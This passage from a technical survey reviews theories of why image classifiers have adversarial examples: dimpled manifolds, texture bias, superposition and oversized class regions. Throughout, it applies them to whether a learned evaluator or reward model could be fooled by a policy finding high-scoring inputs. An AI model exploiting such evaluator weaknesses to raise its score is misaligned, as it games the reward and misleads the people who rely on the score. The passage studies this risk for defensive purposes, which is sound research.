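| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Removing the on-manifold directions increased the distance the attacker had to go by only 2% to 4%, while removing the off-manifold directions made it about four to six times longer. Shamir and colleagues take this as strong support for their model.

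The last column weakens that conclusion. A gradient with no preference for off-manifold directions would produce a similar gap, simply because there are so many more of them. On MNIST and ImageNet, the on-manifold attacks were easier than a random gradient would predict, so the networks were more sensitive to a typical on-manifold direction than to a typical off-manifold one. Only the CIFAR-10 network had the preference that the model predicts. (Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it well.)

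They also split each unrestricted perturbation into its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The on-manifold part alone produced 8% of the total change in the network's scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. This result adds little information beyond the distances. If the network is locally linear and the perturbation follows its gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length, which was about 7%, 3% and 3%.

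Another concern is that the autoencoder only approximates the manifold. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the reconstruction was about 260 times as far from the image as the adversarial example was, yet the manifold's directions were measured at the reconstruction. Shamir and colleagues argue that their codes may be too long, in which case the attacks are even closer to perpendicular to the manifold than they seem. But the attacks could also be less perpendicular than they seem. If an autoencoder blurs fine texture, real variation in texture counts as off-manifold, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that fine detail carries some information about the label in CIFAR-10.

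On the smaller images, the on-manifold changes made visual sense. One attack added a loop to the top of a 7 to turn it into a 9, and another gave a plane the narrow neck of a bird. But on ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were too small to see. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels. A change of length 0.849 spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values alters each one by about 0.002, or about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

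This is a bigger problem for the model than they suggest. If the measured directions follow the manifold, the ImageNet classifier also has invisible adversarial examples on the manifold, and steep slopes off the manifold can't explain those. Haldar and colleagues raise the related objection that reducing images to their main principal components has not made networks more robust in practice, although it removes many off-manifold directions. This objection isn't decisive, because a flat subspace large enough to contain a curved manifold still includes many directions that lead off the manifold.

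### Grown or left over?

Shamir and colleagues think that training creates the steep off-manifold slopes. Melamed and colleagues proved that for data in a flat subspace, the slopes are left over from the random starting weights. They describe their theorem as a continuation of the work on dimpled manifolds, but it explains the slope g differently. A leftover slope would be enough to produce dimples, because training changes N(x), which moves the boundary at height −N(x)/g even if g stays the same.

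The three-dimensional picture can mislead here because it has only one off-manifold direction, height. Each update to a first-layer neuron is a multiple of a training point, and every point on the sheet has a height of 0.5, so the updates change the weights on height and can affect g. This happens only because the sheet doesn't pass through the origin, and such an offset lets training change the weights along only one off-manifold direction. If a flat 32-dimensional dataset is offset from the origin in a 784-dimensional space, gradient descent leaves the weights along 751 of the 752 off-manifold directions at their starting values.

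Real images are not confined to a flat subspace, and for them a rough comparison favours Shamir and colleagues. In the earlier 784-dimensional example, the leftover slope put the boundary about 7.2 away, whereas the off-manifold attacks on MNIST needed a distance of only 1.05. Unless the MNIST network's outputs were unusually small, its slope was several times steeper than leftover weights would make it. The comparison is rough because that network also had an extra layer and ten classes, but training probably amplified the initial slope.

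The more important disagreement is about whether the boundary has to cling to the data at all. Melamed and colleagues trained networks on 25 points in a plane within a three-dimensional space. With default settings, moving a point a fairly small distance perpendicular to the plane took it across the boundary. With smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the plane, close to the vertical boundary that networks don't form according to the dimpled manifold model. Whether the boundary clings therefore seems to depend on how developers train the network, at least when the data are flat.

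### Deeper dimples

The revised paper explains adversarial training as, in effect, making the manifold thicker. Suppose the boundary is a distance ε from every image, and the attack goes another ε past it to produce a confident wrong answer. The adversarial examples are then 2ε from the manifold. Shamir and colleagues argue that training on these examples should change the clinging phase little, because they are still close to the original images, but the dimples have to become about 2ε deeper. They plot two networks that started from the same weights, and the adversarially trained one has deeper dimples.

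Deeper dimples take longer to form and need sharper turns between neighbouring clusters, so the boundary may miss some small clusters. This would explain why adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. When a dimple is deep, the shortest way across the boundary may also run partly along the manifold, towards real images of another class, which would explain why the changes that fool robust networks partly resemble the target class.

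Two other papers fit the idea of a thicker manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* reports that, on an artificial image task, confining attacks to the manifold removed 90% of adversarial errors. Training with Gaussian noise, which thickens the manifold in every direction, had a similar effect. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues find that training on off-manifold adversarial examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold ones improves accuracy on new data. In the dimpled manifold model, the off-manifold examples deepen the dimples and the on-manifold ones act more like extra training images.

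If the model is right, adversarial training should move adversarial examples farther away but not eliminate them. The boundary still passes underneath the red images, so a slightly longer step in the same off-manifold direction still crosses it. A learned evaluator trained this way could meet the nearby standard for distances smaller than the depth of its dimples, probably with some loss of accuracy. It would still fail the everywhere standard, because vast regions of inputs beyond the dimples would score like good answers while resembling nothing in the data.

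## Texture bias

Networks may also have adversarial examples because they rely on the wrong features of an image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by surface texture, while people go by shape. If a network mostly responds to texture, an attacker may only have to disturb the texture to fool it, which takes much smaller changes than redrawing an outline.

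### The cue-conflict test

Networks do badly on silhouettes and line drawings, which have a shape but almost no texture. However, they might fail simply because such pictures look so different from the photographs they were trained on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture suggest different answers. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three guesses.

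The full test has 1,280 images, made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures in 16 everyday categories. The four networks in the main comparison had classified all the source pictures correctly. Ten people also took the test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on a category. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

The shape-bias score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues. If nₛ answers match the shape and nₜ match the texture,

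shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ).

People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. In a separate experiment, people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and pick the texture.

### Training on restyled images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the bias came from the architecture or the data by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicates the label in these images, but the outline mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%.

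The restyled images seem to force a network to combine information from distant parts of the picture. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers trained and tested this network on restyled images, the figure was 10%, compared with 79% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. So local detail is enough to do fairly well on ImageNet, and training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn anything harder. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also suggests that texture bias comes from training rather than architecture. Adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images reduced the bias, while random cropping increased it.

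Geirhos and colleagues' claims about robustness concern image distortions. They tested several, including random noise, changes of contrast, and filters that remove coarse or fine detail. The network trained on restyled images did better than the ordinary one on all of them except blurring, although it had seen none of them in training. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 corruptions such as snow and motion blur, training on restyled and ordinary images together reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3.

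A stronger shape bias did not always help on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. The network trained only on restyled images had a shape bias of 81%, but its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. Geirhos and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks or claim that texture bias causes adversarial examples.

### From distortions to attacks

A reasonable argument supports that stronger claim. Texture consists of small local contrasts repeated across a surface. An attacker who may change every pixel slightly can alter these contrasts everywhere at once, and a network that adds up evidence from many patches will add up the errors too. Networks trained on the same photographs would learn the same textures, so attacks would transfer between them. People would be unaffected because they recognize objects by their outlines.

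If the claim is right, training networks to be robust should make them rely less on texture, and training them to rely less on texture should make them robust. The evidence is much better for the first prediction.

### Robust networks and shape

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang and Zhu compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on altered test images. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they restyled the images that each network classified correctly. The ordinary network still got 7% of them right, while networks trained against PGD got 18% to 21%. An ordinary network whose training they had cut short also got 7%, so lower accuracy on clean images does not explain the difference. When they cut the images into patches and shuffled them, which preserves texture and destroys shape, the adversarially trained networks usually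 lost more accuracy than the ordinary one. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also reports that robust networks do better than ordinary ones on restyled images and silhouettes.

But in Zhang and Zhu's results, tolerance of new textures is not closely related to robustness. They trained one network against changes of up to 1 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and another against changes of up to 8. The two had almost the same accuracy on restyled images (18.3% and 18.8%), but under a PGD attack of size 8, the first had an accuracy of 0.2% and the second 14.3%.

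The type of attack used in training also matters. Networks trained against attacks that shift and warp the image were about as vulnerable to PGD as ordinary networks. Maps of the pixels that most affect a PGD-trained network's output follow the outlines of objects, but the maps for networks trained against shifting and warping looked different.

Zhang and Zhu asked whether a network less sensitive to texture would be robust even without adversarial training. Their results suggest another reason why robustness and shape bias go together. After a filter removed the fine detail from photographs in the Caltech-256 image collection, an ordinary network classified 16% correctly and an adversarially trained one 71%. When the filter kept only the fine detail, the ordinary network got 17% right and the adversarially trained one 4%. Adversarial training seems to make networks ignore fine detail in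 general, and much of an image's texture is fine detail. The shape bias could therefore be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

Part of the shape bias may also come from the way researchers measure it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same shape-bias score as one with 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it gets worse at recognising textures. They also found that many cue-conflict images are hard to interpret. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the texture.

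Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with clearer images that show either a shape or a texture, and measured how high a network ranks the correct label among all its classes. On the original test, 12 adversarially trained networks had a significantly higher shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50. On the new one, their preference for shape did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's (p = 0.489), and adversarial training did not increase their use of either cue. This weakens the evidence for the first prediction but does not remove it, because Zhang and Zhu measured plain accuracy on restyled images. That accuracy cannot rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

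### Shape-biased networks under attack

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the second prediction more directly. They collected 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, measured their shape bias with the cue-conflict test, and attacked them with PGD. They limited the perturbations to only 0.5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, because larger ones would have reduced most of the networks' accuracy to almost nothing. The table shows six of the networks. The last column divides accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy.

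| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
| Restyled images only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 12.3% | 20% |
| Newer training recipe (TorchVision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 39.9% | 50% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 0.05 | 0.24 | 75.6% | 46.9% | 62% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity limit 1 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity limit 8 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

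The network trained on restyled images had the highest shape bias of the six but was the easiest to fool, even after accounting for its lower accuracy on ordinary images. The network with the weakest adversarial training in the table was almost as texture-biased as the ordinary network, but kept more than twice as much of its accuracy under attack. Losing most of its texture bias is therefore neither enough to make a network robust nor necessary for a considerable gain in robustness.

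Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy under attack among the adversarially trained networks peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. They suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best. The fall at higher shape bias may have a simpler explanation, based on the last column. Stronger adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy, which limits accuracy under attack, but the share of ordinary accuracy that the networks kept under attack continued to rise.

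The attack was rather crude, because its step size was 2 and its limit was 0.5, so each step pushed pixels straight to the edge of the permitted range. A better attack might lower some of these figures, especially the 39.9% for the newer recipe. It could not raise the 12.3% for the network trained on restyled images, so the main result against the stronger claim would still hold.

Large modern models also have a higher shape bias than ResNet-50. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic architecture as a language model. The paper reports that this model came closer to people on shape bias than any earlier one, and that its robustness improved with scale. But general robustness is a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. Across Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks, accuracy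 under PGD was not correlated with accuracy on most of the other benchmarks, which included corrupted images and sketches.

Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, have shape biases between those of ResNet-50 and people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured shape biases of roughly 53% to 74% when they asked such models to choose a category. Rewording the question moved one model's score between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. Rewording does not change the image network's weights, so an attack that corrupts that network's output would presumably work at either score. A model's shape bias partly reflects how it chooses between cues it has already detected, and an attacker can interfere with the detection.

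### Are these networks texture-biased at all?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They argue that the cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, which may differ from the cue it needs for ordinary photographs. They also object that the borrowed textures often contain pieces of outline and cover the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image than the shape class. They add that the human participants chose between buttons with silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

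They instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They shuffled the image in a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt its overall shape, and in a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

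| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends most on local shape. Better training reduced that dependence considerably, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored very close to people. But Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied more on texture in satellite and aerial images, so the cue networks rely on most seems to depend on the data.

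The manipulations were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison. In a check with nearly the same filter settings, the smoothed images kept about 52% of their texture, as measured by fine local variation. The 6-by-6 shuffle kept only about 18% of the shape, as measured by edge structure. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle destroyed more of the picture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce each cue without removing it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

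Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They computed a fixed set of simple image features and measured J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a manipulation is then

1 − J(after) / J(before),

which is zero if the categories are as easy to separate as before. They compared Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, with a warping of the image that suppresses shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

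This reply doesn't settle the dispute either. Jiang and colleagues matched the damage, but they also replaced the shuffle and the edge-preserving filter. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each new manipulation, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%). The choice of manipulation may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blur also weakens outlines, so some of the lost accuracy could come from damage to shape.

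For adversarial examples, the dispute matters less than it may seem. Both sides find that ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on local detail, whether we call it texture or local shape. The stronger claim is no better supported if it blames local detail instead of texture, because the network trained on the restyled images, where local detail was nearly useless, was still easy to fool.

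### When the cue stops predicting the label

If reliance on the wrong cue causes the weakness, then training on data in which that cue no longer predicts the label should remove the weakness, because using the cue no longer helps the network predict the label. Training on the restyled images, in which texture doesn't predict the label, did remove many errors caused by misleading texture. For example, a network trained on them usually recognises a cat with elephant skin as a cat. However, this training did not remove the errors that PGD finds.

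One reason is that a cat with elephant skin is far from any ordinary photograph. Repainting an image visibly changes nearly every pixel, while the nearby standard concerns changes too small to see. Random repainting is also a weak substitute for an attack, because each training image appeared in the style of one randomly chosen painting, while an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage.

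A more basic reason is that a network can use the right cue and still be too sensitive to small changes in it. Handwritten digits have almost no texture, so a classifier has to go by shape, yet the one Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s was easy to fool. A network can also detect shape from very fine detail, such as sharp edges, and small changes can disturb these as well as textures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network trained on restyled images did badly on blurred ones partly because it relied on sharp edges. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the same network was better than the ordinary one at classifying images from their fine detail alone.

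Developers should be able to remove a known bias from a learned evaluator by balancing the data, for example so that longer answers are not usually the better ones. This should stop a policy from raising its score through length alone. To meet the nearby standard, the evaluator's score would also have to change slowly when any feature it still uses changes slightly, and balancing the data does nothing to ensure that.

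## Superposition and oversized class regions

Training on restyled images changed which features a network uses but left it easy to fool, so the weakness may come from how the network stores them. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons, and an attacker can exploit the resulting interference. Another recent explanation is that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is so large that every image lies close to it.

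### More features than neurons

A layer of m neurons outputs m numbers, which we can treat as a point in an m-dimensional space. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent features, such as fur or a curved edge, as directions in this space. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. It works fairly well because most features are absent from most inputs, so few overlaps matter for any one input.

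Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses n features into m hidden units and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW, which reconstructs the first feature, is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition it is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). Before the bias b and the ReLU, the first output is then

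x₁ + ε₂x₂ + ε₃x₃ + … + εₙxₙ,

where εᵢ is the overlap between feature i and the first feature. Everything after x₁ is interference.

Suppose 100 features of equal strength share 20 hidden units. The typical overlap between two features is at least about 0.2, however the network arranges them. If an ordinary input contains two features other than the first, each at a strength of 0.5, they add at most about 0.2 to the first feature's signal, and a slightly negative bias can cancel that. An attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.05, matching the sign of each change to the sign of that feature's overlap with the first. The interference is then 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99, about as much as if the first feature were fully present.

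This is the same dot product as in the linearity hypothesis, with overlaps in place of weights. How much superposition helps the attacker depends on how we measure the size of the change. Without superposition, an attacker under an L-infinity limit of 0.05 could move the output by only 0.05. Superposition makes that attack about 21 times stronger, but under an L2 limit it makes the attack only about 2.2 times stronger.

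Elhage and colleagues limited the L2 norm of each attack to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly because most of the ReLUs were almost always off, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension, measured as the sum of the squared entries of W divided by m.

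They also point out that more data may not help, because even with unlimited data, the network reconstructs sparse features best by using superposition, which leaves it open to attack. But they are hesitant to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Cause and effect in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and varied the share of features present in a typical input from 100% down to 10%. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were easier to fool, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, in which each feature overlaps with only one other.

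Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis think this would work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attacker to use.

They then tested the opposite direction by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones at the same sparsity. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number.

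The evidence is much weaker for real networks. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, so Gorton and Lewis instead changed its robustness and measured the effect on superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of candidate features and reconstructs a layer's activity from the few that are active at once. Autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 active features reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained ResNet18s than in ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they know of no other change that could explain it.

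Each image may activate fewer features in a robust network. The network's activity would then be easier to reconstruct from eight features, even if the total number of features and their overlaps stayed the same. This is fairly plausible, since Zhang and Zhu's results suggest that adversarial training makes networks ignore fine detail. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn of untested confounds in this measurement in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

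Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351. This fits an attack that pushes on many features at once, but the fast gradient sign method raised the number only to 128.

The experiments therefore showed causation in both directions only in the toy networks. The ResNet18 experiment suggests that making a network robust reduces its superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition made the network vulnerable.

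### Robust networks with more features

If superposition causes adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

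F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active features count as 4. If one of them has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to a factor of two on easy two-class problems and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class problems. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deep layers ended up with up to four times more. The deep-layer increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

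The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may be smaller than it looks. Their ResNet18s had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which leaves less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. F also doesn't measure the angles between features, so a robust network could store more features in a safer arrangement. Still, the results rule out the simple version of the hypothesis, in which robust networks always have less superposition.

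### Taking the overlap away

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, removed the overlap in an artificial task. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and a linear network had to pass it through a narrow layer and pick the class with the most evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When there were more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attack fell as the ratio of classes to dimensions rose.

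Results on the same task suggest why attacks transfer between networks, which neither the off-manifold account nor the dimpled manifold model explains. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Networks trained on similar photographs might have similar overlaps for the same reason.

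Stevinson and colleagues also put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of the classes it was not aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But Shi and colleagues point out that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. Overlap in the last layer therefore seems to shape the attacks on these networks, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they succeed. Overlaps in earlier layers could still be responsible, but measuring them requires knowing what the features are.

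In transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities, whereas Tanay and Griffin hoped it would remove them. But a higher correlation only means that overlap better predicts the form of an attack, and the network may be no easier to fool. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but do not claim it is necessary.

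### Class regions that almost fill image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the size of a network's class regions. A class region, which they call a "perceptual manifold", is the set of all images for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample an image from a region, they start with random noise and use gradient ascent to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

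They measure a region's dimension mainly with the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the samples along their principal components. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give a ratio of about 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance.

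| Network | Input dimensions | Class region | Natural images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the network's class regions. CLIP's regions contain every image whose match with a given text scores above 0.6. The region for the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" was as large as those for real scenes. (Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 on vague prompts, so the CLIP regions may leave out most real pictures of the thing described.)

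Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space must pass close to every image, including images of other classes. They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, and regions with fewer dimensions were further from random starting images. They describe both trends as clear but don't give a correlation coefficient. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions on average. In one of these networks, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and samples from them looked recognisably like the animals. Samples from nearly all other regions looked like noise.

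### Checking the toy formula

To show how dimension affects distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance at right angles to the ellipsoid's own dimensions. It contains a 6 because the average squared difference between two random pixel values is 1/6. The second term is how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge within those dimensions.

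The paper sets D to 3,072 and draws the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. For small d, the formula gives about 512, close to the plotted value of roughly 500. For d = 3,072, it gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but the paper's simulation gives about 50. The simulation is right, since an exact calculation for such an ellipsoid gives about 51. The formula's result is too low because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, and a random image extends furthest beyond the ellipsoid along its shortest axes.

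Neither figure is small enough to explain adversarial examples, since changing all 3,072 values by 8 on the 0-to-255 scale produces a squared distance of only about 3. Dimension alone doesn't determine the distance, because a region must also be wide in most of its directions to lie close to everything. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but by the formula, the average squared distance from a random image to the ball is about 468.

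### Dimensions inherited from noise

The sampling method raises a more serious problem. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so a million untouched noise images would have a participation ratio of about

1 / (1/3,072 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063.

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores about 3,060, which is almost identical. For inputs with 150,528 dimensions, a million noise images would score about 131,000, which is also close to the measured values.

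We should expect this if the samples hardly move. The search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, and for the least robust networks the squared distance travelled is close to zero, compared with an average squared distance of 512 between two random images. The samples therefore keep the spread of their starting points, so the high dimension is largely a result of how it is measured.

The measurement still shows that next to almost any noise image there is another that the network confidently assigns to whichever class we choose, so the network fails the everywhere standard across almost all of the input space. But this means only that noise images have adversarial examples too, so it can't independently explain why photographs have them. It also makes the trends across the 18 networks less surprising. The search has to travel further in a robust network, which increases the measured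 distance and gives the samples more opportunity to lose the spread of the noise. Salvatore and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the distance measurements from natural images, but that check doesn't cover dimension.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, took random flat slices of input space through a training image and searched each slice for an image the network assigns to a different class. If slices of d dimensions are just large enough to contain such an image, the class region has roughly 3,072 − d dimensions. On CIFAR-10, every class region of an ordinary network had more than 3,000 dimensions, so the high figure doesn't depend on starting from noise. However, a slice is more likely to hit a region that comes close to the training image, so this method may partly measure closeness as well as dimension.

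Fort and colleagues also found that class regions had more dimensions in networks that were more resistant to random noise and image corruptions, in wider networks, and in networks trained on more data. A large class region is therefore not a fault in itself. These results don't contradict the trend across the 18 networks, because resistance to corruption is a poor predictor of resistance to attacks.

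The account also does not explain why training would produce such large regions. One possible explanation, from the off-manifold account, is that the training data do little to constrain what a network does with noise.

### Wider networks or smaller regions

If superposition is the main cause, a network needs more capacity or fewer features to be robust. To avoid all overlap, the toy network would need 100 hidden units instead of 20, or it would have to drop 80 of its 100 features. Gorton and Lewis call this trade-off fundamental and unavoidable. Developers could still make a network more robust by widening it, and Bereska and colleagues' finding that wide networks can gain features during adversarial training suggests that this need not reduce accuracy. A learned evaluator could then meet the nearby standard if it were wide enough for the features it needs, but nobody can list those features,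 so the required width is unknown. A reward model that outputs a single score has no competing classes in its last layer, so any harmful overlaps would have to be in earlier layers, where they are harder to find.

If Salvatore and colleagues are right, training has to shrink each class region until it has about as many dimensions as the images people would put in that class. The best networks would have to go from about 250 dimensions to about 10. The nearby standard probably requires less, because a region can be enormous and still be far from ordinary photographs. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% although its class regions had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions.

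The requirement is much more reasonable for the everywhere standard, because an evaluator with a vast region of high-scoring nonsense can't meet that standard. Shrinking the region is not enough, though, because a small region can still be in the wrong place. Even in the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

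## Whether adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold

According to both the off-manifold account and the dimpled manifold model, adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If all of them did, an evaluator that received only ordinary inputs might be safe. But an adversarial example on the manifold is a realistic input that the evaluator gets wrong, so a policy could find one without writing anything strange. Boundary tilting, texture bias and superposition all allow such examples.

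The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know exactly which inputs are possible.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (an early version was titled *Adversarial Spheres*), trained networks to tell apart two spheres centred at the origin of a 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. An input is on the manifold if its length is exactly 1 or 1.3, and its length determines its class. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

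The attack was PGD, except that it rescaled the point to its original length after each step, so the point stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. So a typical input had a misclassified point close to it on the manifold, although random sampling had found no errors.

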